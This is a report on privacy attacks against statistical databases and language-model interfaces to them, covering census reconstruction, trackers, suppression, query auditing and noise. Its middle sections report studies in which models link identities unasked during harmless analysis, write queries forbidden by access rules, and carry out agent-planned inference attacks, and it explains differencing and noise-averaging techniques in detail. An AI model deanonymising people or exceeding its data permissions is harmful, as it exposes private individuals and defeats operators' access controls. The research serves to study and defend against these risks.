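Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each attaches identities to the records differently. The Bureau had used just one, and without proof that it was unique or that most reconstructions agreed, he considered the Bureau's claims of confirmed re-identification "highly suspect". He and Josep Domingo-Ferrer continued the argument in a 2023 article, *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*.

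The number of possible reconstructions doesn't show how much they differ. Suppose that a million blocks each contain two women whose races could be swapped without changing any table, and that everything else is certain. There would be 2 to the power of a million possible reconstructions, but they would differ only about those two million women. The 2023 calculation measures how much the reconstructions differ. It disproves Muralidhar's claim for the 97.2 million people whose blocks have only one solution, and puts an upper limit on the possible error for everyone else. He is still right about exact ages, and about many residents of large blocks.

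Attackers can also handle the uncertain blocks. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023) generated many candidate reconstructions and ranked records by how often they appeared, since a record that appears in nearly every candidate is probably real. The top-ranked records were right more often than guesses based on the population's general make-up, so the method was using information from the published tables. Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* compares such tables to a lock that the right tools can pick. Keller and Abowd (2023) cited the study by Dick and colleagues as further evidence that reconstruction compromises confidentiality.

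These results also weaken Ruggles's argument, made in reply to the blog post, that a private investigator would give up after noticing that most of the reconstructed data were incorrect. Most of the records are incorrect if age must match exactly, but an investigator can check which blocks have only one solution and ignore the others.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's claim that reconstruction differs from reidentification is harder to dispute than their claim that reconstruction is difficult. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) gives separate success rates for rebuilding a record correctly and matching it to the right person. In the Bureau's experiment, rebuilding records worked very well, but matching them depended on the attacker's list of named people and often failed with the files on sale in 2010. Abowd and colleagues reply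 that better lists were available by 2020.

The attack also revealed only race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know already. Abowd and colleagues respond that race and ethnicity were just examples, and that the same method could show whether someone was in a same-sex marriage, had adopted a child, or had more people in the home than the lease allowed. This is plausible because the Bureau also published tables on household relationships. However, the team only sketched how to add those tables to the attack, so nobody knows how accurate the extended attack would be.

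The Bureau's central claim holds up. Outsiders could rebuild most records closely, know for certain in which blocks the rebuilt records matched the swapped file, and learn some people's race and ethnicity when they could not have guessed it. Probably hundreds of thousands or a few million people were in real danger, compared with the tens or hundreds of millions reported in headlines.

### What carries over to a merged database

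A merged database is harder to reconstruct completely because it has many more columns than the five that the Bureau rebuilt. With two sexes, 38 age bands, 63 race categories and two ethnicities, a resident of a given block could have any of 9,576 different records. Adding ten yes/no facts, such as whether the person claims disability benefit, raises that to about 9.8 million. With that many possibilities, sixteen statistics per person would narrow down each record much less.

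However, few attackers need a complete reconstruction. Someone who wants to know whether a neighbour claims disability benefit needs only one value from one record, and a live system lets them choose the questions. Even with the fixed census tables, adding two tables on race to the other 32 raised the number of people in blocks with a single solution from 82.9 million to 97.2 million. If a grounded model answers any question about groups, an attacker can work out which possibilities remain and ask for a count that distinguishes between them. For example, if earlier answers show that one of two women of different ages on a block claims the benefit, asking how many women of one of those ages claim it will show which woman it is.

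An attacker questioning a merged database is also likely to have a better list than the commercial files used in the census experiment. The team had to build its accurate list from confidential data, as a worst case, but a benefits officer, hospital clerk or tax office employee already has accurate names, addresses and birth dates at work. If such people can question the database, the 2.30 million correct matches made with the accurate list are a better guide to the danger than the 560,000 made with the commercial files.

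Swapping would protect a merged database less well than it protected the census. Swapping the working records would send families' benefits to the wrong addresses, so a government would need a separate copy for statistical questions. Even in that copy, the kind of swapping used in 2010 would change only where a household appears to live. Each row would still hold a person's true salary, employer and diagnosis, so the payroll clerk who knows an employee's salary would not need the address to look for that employee's diagnosis.

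## What do language models add to the risk?

Differencing, reconstruction and linkage attacks are all older than language models, and an attacker with enough time and training can carry them out with ordinary software. Language models reduce the time and training needed. They can also identify people when nobody asked them to, send far more questions than a person could type, and leak records through the interface that answers legitimate questions. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested these risks on film ratings, interviews and sample business databases. None attacked a real merged government database, so their success rates don't predict how often an attack on one would work.

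### Linkage without an expert

In 2006 Netflix released its customers' film ratings without names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that a few known ratings could be enough to find a customer's whole rating history. Their method took specialist work, such as giving rare films extra weight and setting how far the best match had to stand out from the rest. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave the same task to language models with only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The models could run code but could not search the web.

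Each test used the histories of 1,000 customers. The team took two to eight ratings from one customer's history, changed about half of them by one star, and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The model then had to identify which history the ratings came from.

| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
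| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With four or more ratings, the classical method already found at least nine in ten customers, which left the models little room to improve. With two ratings, GPT-5 did about 20 points better than the classical method, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse and its results varied widely between pools of customers. GPT-5's lead may be partly because it guessed more often. It used small differences in dates and ratings to choose between candidates, where Claude 4.5 often left several open.

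For a merged database, the labour that language models save matters more than the accuracy they add. A payroll clerk who knows two or three facts about an employee can make a request in plain English instead of designing a matching method. Two imprecise ratings would not single out anyone in a national file, because finding one person in the whole United States takes 28.3 yes/no facts that each halve the pool, compared with about ten for a pool of 1,000. But people who look up an acquaintance usually know roughly where that person lives or works, which can cut the pool to a few thousand before they use any other facts.

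Language models can also link free text, which older matching methods handled badly. A merged database would contain such text in letters and case notes. Ko and colleagues gave an agent with web access 40 nameless search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. The team confirmed ten of the agent's identifications from public sources. They had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so this one-in-four rate is not typical.

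More recent material is just as exposed. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing names and some other details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which described published work. Language models with web search traced six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, so trying all 1,250 interviews would cost less than $625. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

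### Newer models and web search

Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of who gave those interviews, so researchers can't be sure which identifications are right. Wen and Li (*AGENTDOXX*, 2026) avoided this problem by generating 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed the names, blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people, and asked 15 configurations of language models to identify the interviewees.

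The five best configurations each named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of interviews. Web search improved every model tested both with and without it. Even without search, three models named 15–28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. With search, the hard part was finding a page about the right person. Once the person appeared in the search results, the models identified them correctly 91% of the time.

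The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which answers were right. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18–45% of all the names the models proposed were right, compared with 89–97% of those they marked as high confidence. An attacker can therefore run a model on thousands of records and keep only the high-confidence matches, much as an attacker on the 2010 Census could ignore every block with more than one solution.

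Removing names from the text did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews whose interviewee at least one model had identified. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85% of them, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without names. Replacing identifying details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%. Even then, some models' responses pointed out the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right answer.

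The rate of nearly one in two applies only to people who have put a lot about themselves online. When Wen and Li searched for matches to all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 that they considered verified, or 3.4%. Most residents of a country have left less on the web than the Reddit users had. However, an agent with access to a merged database would not need the web. If it could read both a health extract without names and a tax file with names, it would have a list of nearly everyone to match against.

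### Linkage that nobody asked for

An official might use a language model for ordinary analysis and receive someone's identity anyway. Ko and colleagues tested for this with 60 pairs of small invented tables, where only one table in each pair included identities. Each table had ten records, and exactly one person appeared in both tables of a pair. The paired tables shared five columns, two of which held rare and distinctive facts.

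The team gave the models the same two data tables with three different requests. The first was a harmless question, such as whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more. The second asked the model to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third asked it to find a particular customer in the table without names. The results table shows how often the models identified the person who appeared in both data tables.

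| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

On the harmless requests, Claude 4.5 made the link in 16 of 20 cases for two of the three kinds of clue tested, and in 14 of 20 for the other. GPT-5 made it in at most five of 20 cases for any kind, so the behaviour depends heavily on the model. GPT-5's rate was no longer low when the user asked for a match, even though the tables were the same.

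The test made linkage easy. Ko and colleagues designed every task to require comparing records across both tables, and with ten rows there were few wrong candidates. They did not test whether a model would do the same among millions of rows. Still, the result matters for a government system because the user did nothing wrong. A filter that looks for suspicious requests would let through a question about reviews and spending, and the answer would reveal the person's identity to an official who might have no right to know it.

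### Volume

Reconstructing a database takes about as many questions as there are people in it, which once required either long manual work or a purpose-built program. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a single US Department of Education site on 17 June 2026, apparently while looking up school statistics. The team, led by the AI research organisation Transluce, found no case of agents gaining access to non-public data.

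The reconstruction attack with specially chosen groups uses two questions per person, so covering a town of 100,000 would take 200,000 questions. A person who typed one question a minute for eight hours a day would need 417 days to send them.

The requests to the Education Department were not an attempt at reconstruction, and simple programs have been able to send requests this fast for decades. But with an agent, someone with no programming skill can now generate a large number of queries by asking one innocent question. If that becomes common, a system's operators will find it harder to treat heavy use as a sign of an attack.

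### Can the model follow access rules?

The question interface can also leak data directly. With retrieval, whole records enter the prompt, and the model may repeat more of them than the question requires. With text-to-SQL, the model may write a query that the user has no right to run. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, lists tests of whether ordinary questions can extract a collection of documents, whether an agent's stored memory reveals earlier users' data, and whether a database interface writes queries that expose sensitive facts.

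The largest of the database tests checks whether models obey access rules. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and colleagues (2026) took 53 databases from three public test sets. For each database they invented plausible staff roles, such as sales analyst, and listed the columns each role could read or change. They combined the roles with the test sets' questions to produce 21,502 cases. The model was given the question, the role and its permissions, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table shows the share of cases in which it wrote a forbidden query instead, with the test sets in order of difficulty.

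| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Snowflake-R1-7b is a small model trained specifically for text-to-SQL. On BIRD, it almost never refused, so it broke the rules in 65% of cases, about the share it should have refused. The stronger models did much better but made more mistakes as the databases became more complicated, and a merged government database would be more complicated than any of these.

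Hiding the forbidden columns from GPT-5 mini raised its violation rate on BIRD from 12.7% to 26.8%, because the model built a query from the columns it could see instead of refusing. But most of the extra queries would have returned wrong answers, and the number of queries that would have returned the forbidden answer correctly fell from 43 to about 30 in each run of roughly 1,500 questions.

These figures count forbidden queries that the models wrote. A database that checks each user's permissions would reject those queries, but many organisations do not set up their systems that way. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often connect to the database through one shared account with much wider access than most users should have. The database then cannot identify the user behind a query, so it runs forbidden queries as well as permitted ones.

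Software can also stop the model from writing forbidden queries. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested restricting the model's output as it wrote each query, which cut leakage to 0% for every open-source model tested on two test sets. On one of the two, every alternative method left some leakage.

### Piecing facts together from permitted answers

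Column permissions do not prevent differencing, because both questions that exposed the 47-year-old vet could use columns the user was allowed to query. Fei and colleagues did not test this kind of inference. Two other groups have measured it. One tested whether models can recognise a dangerous sequence of questions, and the other attacked complete systems.

In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can recognize when answering a question would break a privacy rule. They gave each model a rule, such as a ban on learning both a student's name and whether that student has a learning disability, along with the database's schema, any earlier questions and the next question. On SecureSQL, an existing set of 932 cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

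The ShieldSQL test has 540 conversations and covers nine ways of extracting a protected fact over several questions. GPT-4o correctly classified 79% of the conversations as dangerous or harmless. It caught 92% of those that worked by asking about everyone outside a group, but only half of those that relied on inference from aggregates such as totals and averages. Its scores imply that it missed about 31% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones.

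Liu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to reason about these risks. On ShieldSQL it missed only about 15% of the dangerous conversations, but it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. The training examples came from the same automated process as the test, which probably inflated these results. On SecureSQL, which another team built, the trained model scored 64%, only four points above GPT-4o. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do better, but a model that misses even a few dangerous conversations is weak protection against a user who can keep trying.

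Wang and colleagues attacked six complete systems, including two commercial ones, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent, using sample business databases. In one kind of attack, the attacker asked a series of permitted questions and combined the answers. In another, the attacker gave the agent one broad goal and left it to plan the questions itself. They made 25 attempts of each kind on each system. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

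| Who planned the questions | Databricks | BigQuery | Four open-source systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | 0% | 12% | 8–44% |
| The agent | 4% | 12% | 20–40% |

The commercial systems resisted most attempts. Each cell had 25 attempts, so 12% is three successes and 4% is one. The difference between the two companies' products may therefore be chance. The team also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, so a success does not necessarily mean the attacker recovered a complete record.

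Agent-planned attempts are more worrying for a government because the attacker only has to give the agent a goal and doesn't need to understand differencing, as they would to plan the questions themselves. Better models reduced this risk without removing it. Wang and colleagues tested four models in one of the open-source systems. Agent-planned attempts succeeded 40% of the time with DeepSeek V3.2 and 4–8% of the time with the other three. Attacker-planned attempts succeeded 16–44% of the time across the four models. A model is more likely to detect the purpose of a goal stated in one sentence than the purpose of a series of ordinary questions.

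### Does it help to tell the model to protect privacy?

An operator can give the model a standing instruction not to identify people. Ko and colleagues found that this works well on harmless tasks. Claude 4.5 made unrequested links in 77% of cases without the instruction and 7% with it, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 97% to 92%. GPT-5 stopped making such links, and its completion rate fell from 87% to 77%.

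With a blanket instruction in place, Claude 4.5 completed far fewer tasks when the user asked about a particular person. It made the link in 3% of cases instead of 98%, but its completion rate fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's links fell from 85% to 2%, and its completion rate only from 87% to 82%. An official might make some of these requests for a lawful reason, such as checking whether a suspected fraudster appears in a second file, and a blanket instruction gives the model no means of distinguishing that official from someone who is merely curious.

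Wen and Li found larger gaps in the protection. On their 143 interviews, a privacy instruction cut average accuracy at naming the right person from 75% to 22%, but the effect varied greatly between models. Two configurations stopped naming the right person entirely, while Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it.

The instruction also had less effect on what the models looked up than on what they said. The interviewee's name appeared in the search results in 44% of runs, down from 77%. In 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it, and 58% of such answers still described the person by details such as job, employer and field of research. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under the instruction, but it had retrieved the right person in 62% of the interviews. In a government system, those names could remain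 in the agent's logs.

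## Do suppression and coarsening work when users can ask follow-up questions?

Statistics offices developed suppression (withholding some figures) and coarsening (making others less precise) long before language models could apply them. They designed both methods for tables that they check once and then publish, but users of a language model grounded in a database can read one answer and then ask another question.

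### Hiding and blurring in a fixed table

Denning and Schlorer illustrate the methods on a table of 165 records. Suppose that it counts an agency's staff by pay grade and office.

| Grade | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Office 4 | Office 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 23 | 40 |
| C | 13 | 18 | 2 | 27 | 4 | 64 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 35 |
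| Total | 28 | 25 | 41 | 38 | 33 | 165 |

Office 4 has only one person on grade B. A reader learns little from the count, because anyone who can find her in the table already knows her grade and office. But a matching table of total salaries reveals her salary, because she is the only person in the group. The agency therefore sets a **minimum cell size**, here two, and withholds any smaller cell from both tables. This rule gives businesses too little protection, since one large firm can account for nearly all of a total that covers a dozen firms. The US Census Bureau has also withheld economic totals when a few firms made up more than a set percentage of them.

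A reader can recover a single withheld cell from the totals, because 38 − 7 − 27 − 3 = 1. **Complementary suppression** hides further cells to prevent this subtraction. Suppose the agency also withholds grade B in office 1 and grade D in offices 1 and 4. A reader can still work out that the two hidden grade B cells add up to 7 and the two hidden office 4 cells to 4, but her cell could be anything from 0 to 4. A reader who knows that the agency hides only counts of one and the cells needed to protect them can narrow this to 1 or 3.

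Protecting one cell here meant withholding three harmless ones, and in a table with five attributes the same pattern withholds 32 cells. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of data in a census of jobs and wages at more than 10 million US workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of the census's roughly 3.6 million statistics, and this protects only against an attacker who uses linear algebra and has no outside data. States can also publish figures from their own parts of the data. Webb and colleagues warn that one state's release, combined with the federal tables, could undo the protection of another state's data. Agencies that shared a merged database could expose one another's figures in the same way.

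Coarsening keeps the cells but makes them less precise. **Rounding** to the nearest five turns the count of 1 into 0. The office 4 column then contains 5, 0, 25 and 5, which add up to 35, although the column's total rounds to 40. **Grouping** offices 4 and 5 together puts the woman among 24 grade B staff. **Top-coding** replaces every value above a limit with the limit, so a 104-year-old might appear as "90 or over".

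### Four companies and five totals

A hypothetical example from Dwork and her co-signers shows how coarsening can fail. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The statistics office never publishes a figure for a single company.

Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of staff at the North Bend brewery and bottler, and *c* and *d* the numbers at the South Bend brewery and bottler. If the true numbers are 40, 15, 25 and 10, the office publishes these totals.

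| Published total | Equation |
|---|---|
| Beer businesses in North Bend | *a* + *b* = 55 |
| Beer businesses in South Bend | *c* + *d* = 35 |
| Breweries in the county | *a* + *c* = 65 |
| Bottlers in the county | *b* + *d* = 25 |
| Publicly owned beer businesses | *a* + *d* = 50 |

Adding the brewery total to the publicly owned total and subtracting the South Bend total leaves only the North Bend brewery, counted twice:

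(*a* + *c*) + (*a* + *d*) − (*c* + *d*) = 2*a* = 65 + 50 − 35 = 80

The brewery therefore employs 40 people, and simple subtraction gives the other three numbers.

Dwork and her co-signers conclude that coarsening can't be fixed, but the example shows only that an office can't coarsen each table separately and assume that the whole set is safe. An office that checked all five totals together could withhold the publicly owned total, because 26 different sets of staff numbers fit the other four. If it instead rounded all five to the nearest ten, users could work out only that the brewery has between 33 and 46 staff. Users lose detail either way, but the office can find the problem before it publishes.

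### Where the methods are enough

Suppression and coarsening often give enough protection when an office publishes a few tables about large groups. Dwork and her co-signers accept that both methods were satisfactory for most national series, such as the main economic indicators. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that suppression already protects most of its economic indicators. Subtracting one national total from another rarely isolates anybody, and readers can't ask the office to break the figures down differently.

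Many users prefer these methods because the office does not invent values. Denning and Schlorer reported in 1983 that users often reacted badly to noise, which can produce a negative count or a total of 31.72 children. With suppression, users can at least see that a cell is missing. In a comment on Dwork's post, Simon Kissane points to the 2020 Census figures for Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic community in New York, which include 17 Native Americans. Readers can't tell whether those people exist or the noise created them. The Census Bureau cites similar concerns about accuracy and trust when explaining a June 2026 order that limits it to coarsening and suppression. Rounding also produces false figures, such as the 0 in office 4, but readers know how large the error can be.

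Small places lose the most detail. Quinterno (2026) notes in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that 21% of North Carolina's counties have fewer than 20,000 residents and 59% of its municipalities have no more than 2,500. Rounding does little to protect their small counts, and combining them with neighbouring areas hides the rural and tribal communities that the figures were meant to describe. Without local figures, officials can't calculate a cancer rate or map vacant homes. Mather writes in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* that agencies have generally combined coarsening with other methods instead of relying on it as their main defence.

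### Trackers

A live system can't check all its answers together in advance, because users haven't asked their questions yet. A simple safeguard is a minimum query-set size, *k*. In a database of *n* people, the system refuses questions about groups smaller than *k*. It also refuses questions about groups larger than *n* − *k*, because a user could subtract the answer for such a group from the total to get the answer for the small group left over.

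Denning and colleagues use an invented college with 12 staff to show how differencing, or subtracting one total from another, defeats a rule that every total must cover at least two people. The system refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors because Dodd is the only one. But it gives totals of $90,000 for all women and $75,000 for all women except computer science professors, so Dodd's salary is the difference, $15,000.

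The group subtracted here is a tracker made for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone in the database. To use one, the user needs four totals, all for groups of permitted size.

| Group | Members | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

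The men's and women's totals add up to the whole payroll, $194,000. The two totals that mention computer science professors add up to $209,000, because they count Dodd twice and everyone else once. The difference is again Dodd's salary, $15,000. To find another person's salary, the user replaces "computer science professor" with a description of that person and keeps the division into men and women.

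Raising the minimum helps very little. If the minimum is *k* people in a database of *n*, any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members can serve as a general tracker, so "men" works until the minimum reaches about a quarter of the population. To block it in a country of 340 million, the system would have to refuse every question about fewer than roughly 85 million people. Even then, Denning and colleagues describe a version with two overlapping groups that can work until the minimum reaches a third of the population. Trackers are also easy to find. Schlorer calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers. With text-to-SQL, the user can ask for "men, plus any 47-year-old vet in postcode 4021".

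Rounding the answers to the nearest five slows such attacks. Suppose a user asks how many people on a street claim disability benefit, then asks again with the vet, who lives on another street, included. The true counts differ by at most one, so they usually round to the same number. But if the street has 12 claimants and the vet also claims, the answers are 10 and 15. If she claims, about one in five streets will produce such a jump, so there is only about a 1% chance that pairs of questions about 20 different streets will all fail to show it.

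One kind of coarsening, called partitioning, withstands follow-up questions. The system divides residents into fixed blocks in advance and answers only about whole blocks or combinations of them. As long as the data stay the same, a user can isolate a block but not one person within it. Denning and colleagues mention partitioning as a possible defence.

Partitioning rules out many harmless questions. If the blocks in the staff table merge offices 4 and 5, the system can't report how many people work in office 4. Partitioning also fails to protect someone who moves into a block between two questions, or the members of a block in which everyone claims disability benefit. A grounded model could answer safely from suitable blocks, but its users could not ask "whatever question you like".

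### Checking each question against earlier answers

Query auditing allows more freedom. The system records past questions and refuses any new one whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a person's data. Denning and Schlorer describe Chin and Ozsoyoglu's audit expert, an algorithm that stores each question as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every person included. It then checks whether adding and subtracting rows can isolate one person.

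For the four companies, the audit expert would answer the first four questions in the table and refuse the one about public ownership. If somebody had asked about public ownership earlier, it would have refused a different question. The statistics the system releases therefore depend on the order in which people ask for them.

The number of steps in each check grows with the square of the number of people. For 340 million people, that is about 10¹⁷ steps, which would take a computer more than a day at a trillion steps a second. Denning and Schlorer thought the method might be practical for small databases, but even there it detects only exact disclosures, so it would allow answers that narrowed a salary to within a few dollars.

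Yes/no facts are harder to audit. An example in Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* has four unknowns, which could be whether each of four residents claims a benefit:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1
*y* + *z* = 1
*x* + *z* = 1

Each unknown must be 0 or 1. The last two equations make *x* and *y* equal, and they can't both be 1 because the sum in the first equation would then exceed its total. So *x* and *y* are 0, *w* and *z* are 1, and the user knows all four residents' status. If the unknowns could be any numbers, the equations would have many solutions, and the audit expert would find no disclosure.

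Checking for this in general is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Commercial solvers often handle real data well, as the Census Bureau's reconstruction showed, but the Bureau's team had a fixed set of tables and no user waiting for an answer. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, objects to auditing because of the computation it requires and because a refusal can itself disclose information.

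### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose three residents' monthly benefit payments total $1,500 and a user asks for the largest of the three. If the largest is $500, all three must be $500, so the auditor refuses to answer. If the largest were more than $500, the answer would not reveal which resident received what, so the auditor would give it. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that each resident receives $500. The numbers are adapted from an example by Kobbi Nissim in Shmatikov's lecture.

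Another of Nissim's examples combines a refusal with a harmless-looking answer. Three people have scores between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not reveal any score to within one point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two scores, so the user can infer that both are within a point of 0 or both are within a point of 100. It then reports that the second and third scores add up to 50. The second score can't be near 100, so the first two are at most 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

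In 2005 Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed **simulatable auditing** to solve this problem. The auditor decides whether to answer using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The user could do the same calculation, so a refusal reveals nothing new. After reporting the $1,500 total, such an auditor refuses to give the largest payment, whatever it is, because one possible answer would disclose all three payments.

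This means refusing some questions that would have been safe to answer. With yes/no facts, an auditor that had to rule out every possible disclosure would refuse even the first count, because any count might turn out to be zero or to include the whole group, and either would reveal every member's status. A usable auditor has to accept some unlikely disclosures, and it must make assumptions about the data to judge what is unlikely. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another approach, which works out what each refusal reveals and takes it into account when judging later questions.

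Users can also defeat an auditor by pooling their answers. If two users each ask one of the two questions that exposed the 47-year-old vet, auditing each user's questions separately would catch neither of them. The system could audit everybody's questions together, but then it might refuse a researcher's routine request today because of a stranger's question last year. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) names collusion and the burden of tracking past queries as the main problems with restricting questions.

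Recent work on language models has not solved collusion. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) proposes an audit for retrieval systems that several organisations share. Although the system also adds noise, the audit's guarantee holds only if no more than an assumed number of accounts collude. No audit can record what users already know, either. If a county has only two breweries, the owner of one can subtract their own staff count from the published total of brewery workers to find the other's.

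### When the model declines to answer

A language model that declines to answer is using suppression, and the refusal itself can reveal information. Suppose a model must withhold counts from 1 to 9 but may report zero. A user asks how many 47-year-old vets in the district claim disability benefit. There is only one such vet, so an answer of zero means that she does not claim and a refusal means that she does. If a model reports no psychiatric admissions for nine named neighbours but declines to discuss the tenth, the user has good reason to suspect that the tenth was admitted.

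A text-to-SQL model that has received only the question and the schema can't leak a record by refusing to write a query. With retrieval or an agent, the model may have read the record before it refuses, so its refusal can depend on what the record contains. To meet the standard of simulatable auditing, it would have to decide whether to answer before looking up the record.

A cell withheld from a published table stays withheld no matter how often people look at it, but a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. If a model declines 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer.

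A model can also miss a dangerous series of questions even when its context includes the earlier ones, as GPT-4o's results on ShieldSQL showed. If the system does not carry history between conversations, a user can ask each of the two questions about the vet in a separate conversation. Each conversation then contains a single question about hundreds of people, which the model has no reason to refuse.

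## Does random noise work when questions can be repeated and reworded?

A system can give a slightly wrong answer to a risky question instead of refusing it. Statistics offices in Australia and Britain, and a commercial product called Diffix, let users request their own counts from person-level records. These systems add a little random noise to each count, but without the full guarantee of differential privacy. They are the closest real precedent for a grounded model that answers questions over a merged database, and researchers have repeatedly attacked the methods behind them.

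### Why fresh noise averages away

Suppose a system adds a whole number from −2 to 2 to every count, with each number equally likely, and draws a new number for every answer. The noise has a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ = √2, which is about 1.41. If a user asks the same question *k* times and averages the answers, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by

σ/√*k*.

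One of the two questions about disability claimants in a district leaves out its only 47-year-old vet. If she claims, the true counts are 312 and 311, and one noisy answer to each question can't reliably show the difference. After 100 answers to each, or 200 in total, both averages are typically within 0.14 of the true counts, and the difference between them is typically within about 0.2 of the true difference. A user who decides that she claims whenever the averages differ by more than a half will then be right about 99% of the time.

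Storing each answer and returning it when the same question is asked again protects only against exact repetition. A system can also add fresh noise to a repeated answer by mistake. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and colleagues, 2022) mentions that this can happen when the storage of past answers is broken, or when several copies of one system each generate their own random numbers.

### Tying the noise to the people counted

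The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) make the noise depend on which people a count includes. The ONS describes its version, the **cell-key method**, in *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023).

1. The office gives every record a random number, its record key, which never changes.
2. When a user asks for a count, the software adds up the record keys of everyone in it. In Cantabular, the program that produces the ONS's census tables, it divides the sum by 256 and keeps the remainder, called the cell key.
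3. The software looks up the count and the cell key in a fixed table, which gives the amount to add or subtract.

Suppose three people on a street claim disability benefit and have the keys 41, 200 and 97. The sum is 338, so the cell key is 82. If the table's entry for a count of 3 and a key of 82 is +1, the system reports 4. Every question that selects the same three people gets 4, however the user words it. If a fourth claimant with the key 130 moves in, the cell key becomes 212. The entry for a count of 4 and that key might be −1, so the reported count would fall to 3 although the true count had risen.

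The ONS changes about 14% of the counts in a typical table, mostly small ones, and turns some zeros into ones or twos. It also swaps some households between areas and limits what users can request. Its online table builder combines at most four variables for the smallest areas and doesn't show which rule blocked a table. Several other statistics offices have adopted the cell-key method, according to *iLBA* (2026), a paper on a rival technique. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP215 Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024) describes an ONS plan to use swapping and cell keys for future population and migration statistics. The paper also discusses making record keys from ID numbers, so that a person's key would stay the same when their record changes.

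### What a changed answer gives away

Fixed noise stops a user from averaging out the noise by repeating a question, but it creates another weakness. Two questions that select the same people always get the same answer, so different answers prove that the groups differ.

Suppose the system with noise from −2 to 2 now fixes its noise in this way, and the user asks the two questions about the vet. If she does not claim, both questions select the same people and the answers match. If she claims, the groups have 312 and 311 members and separate noise. Their answers then match only when the noise on the smaller group is exactly one higher, which happens in 4 of the 25 equally likely combinations, or 16%. In the other 84% of cases, the user learns from a single pair of questions that she claims. The user can repeat the test among female claimants and among claimants in their forties. If she claims,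 there is only a 0.4% chance that all three pairs match, so the user can now do with six questions what took 200 with fresh noise.

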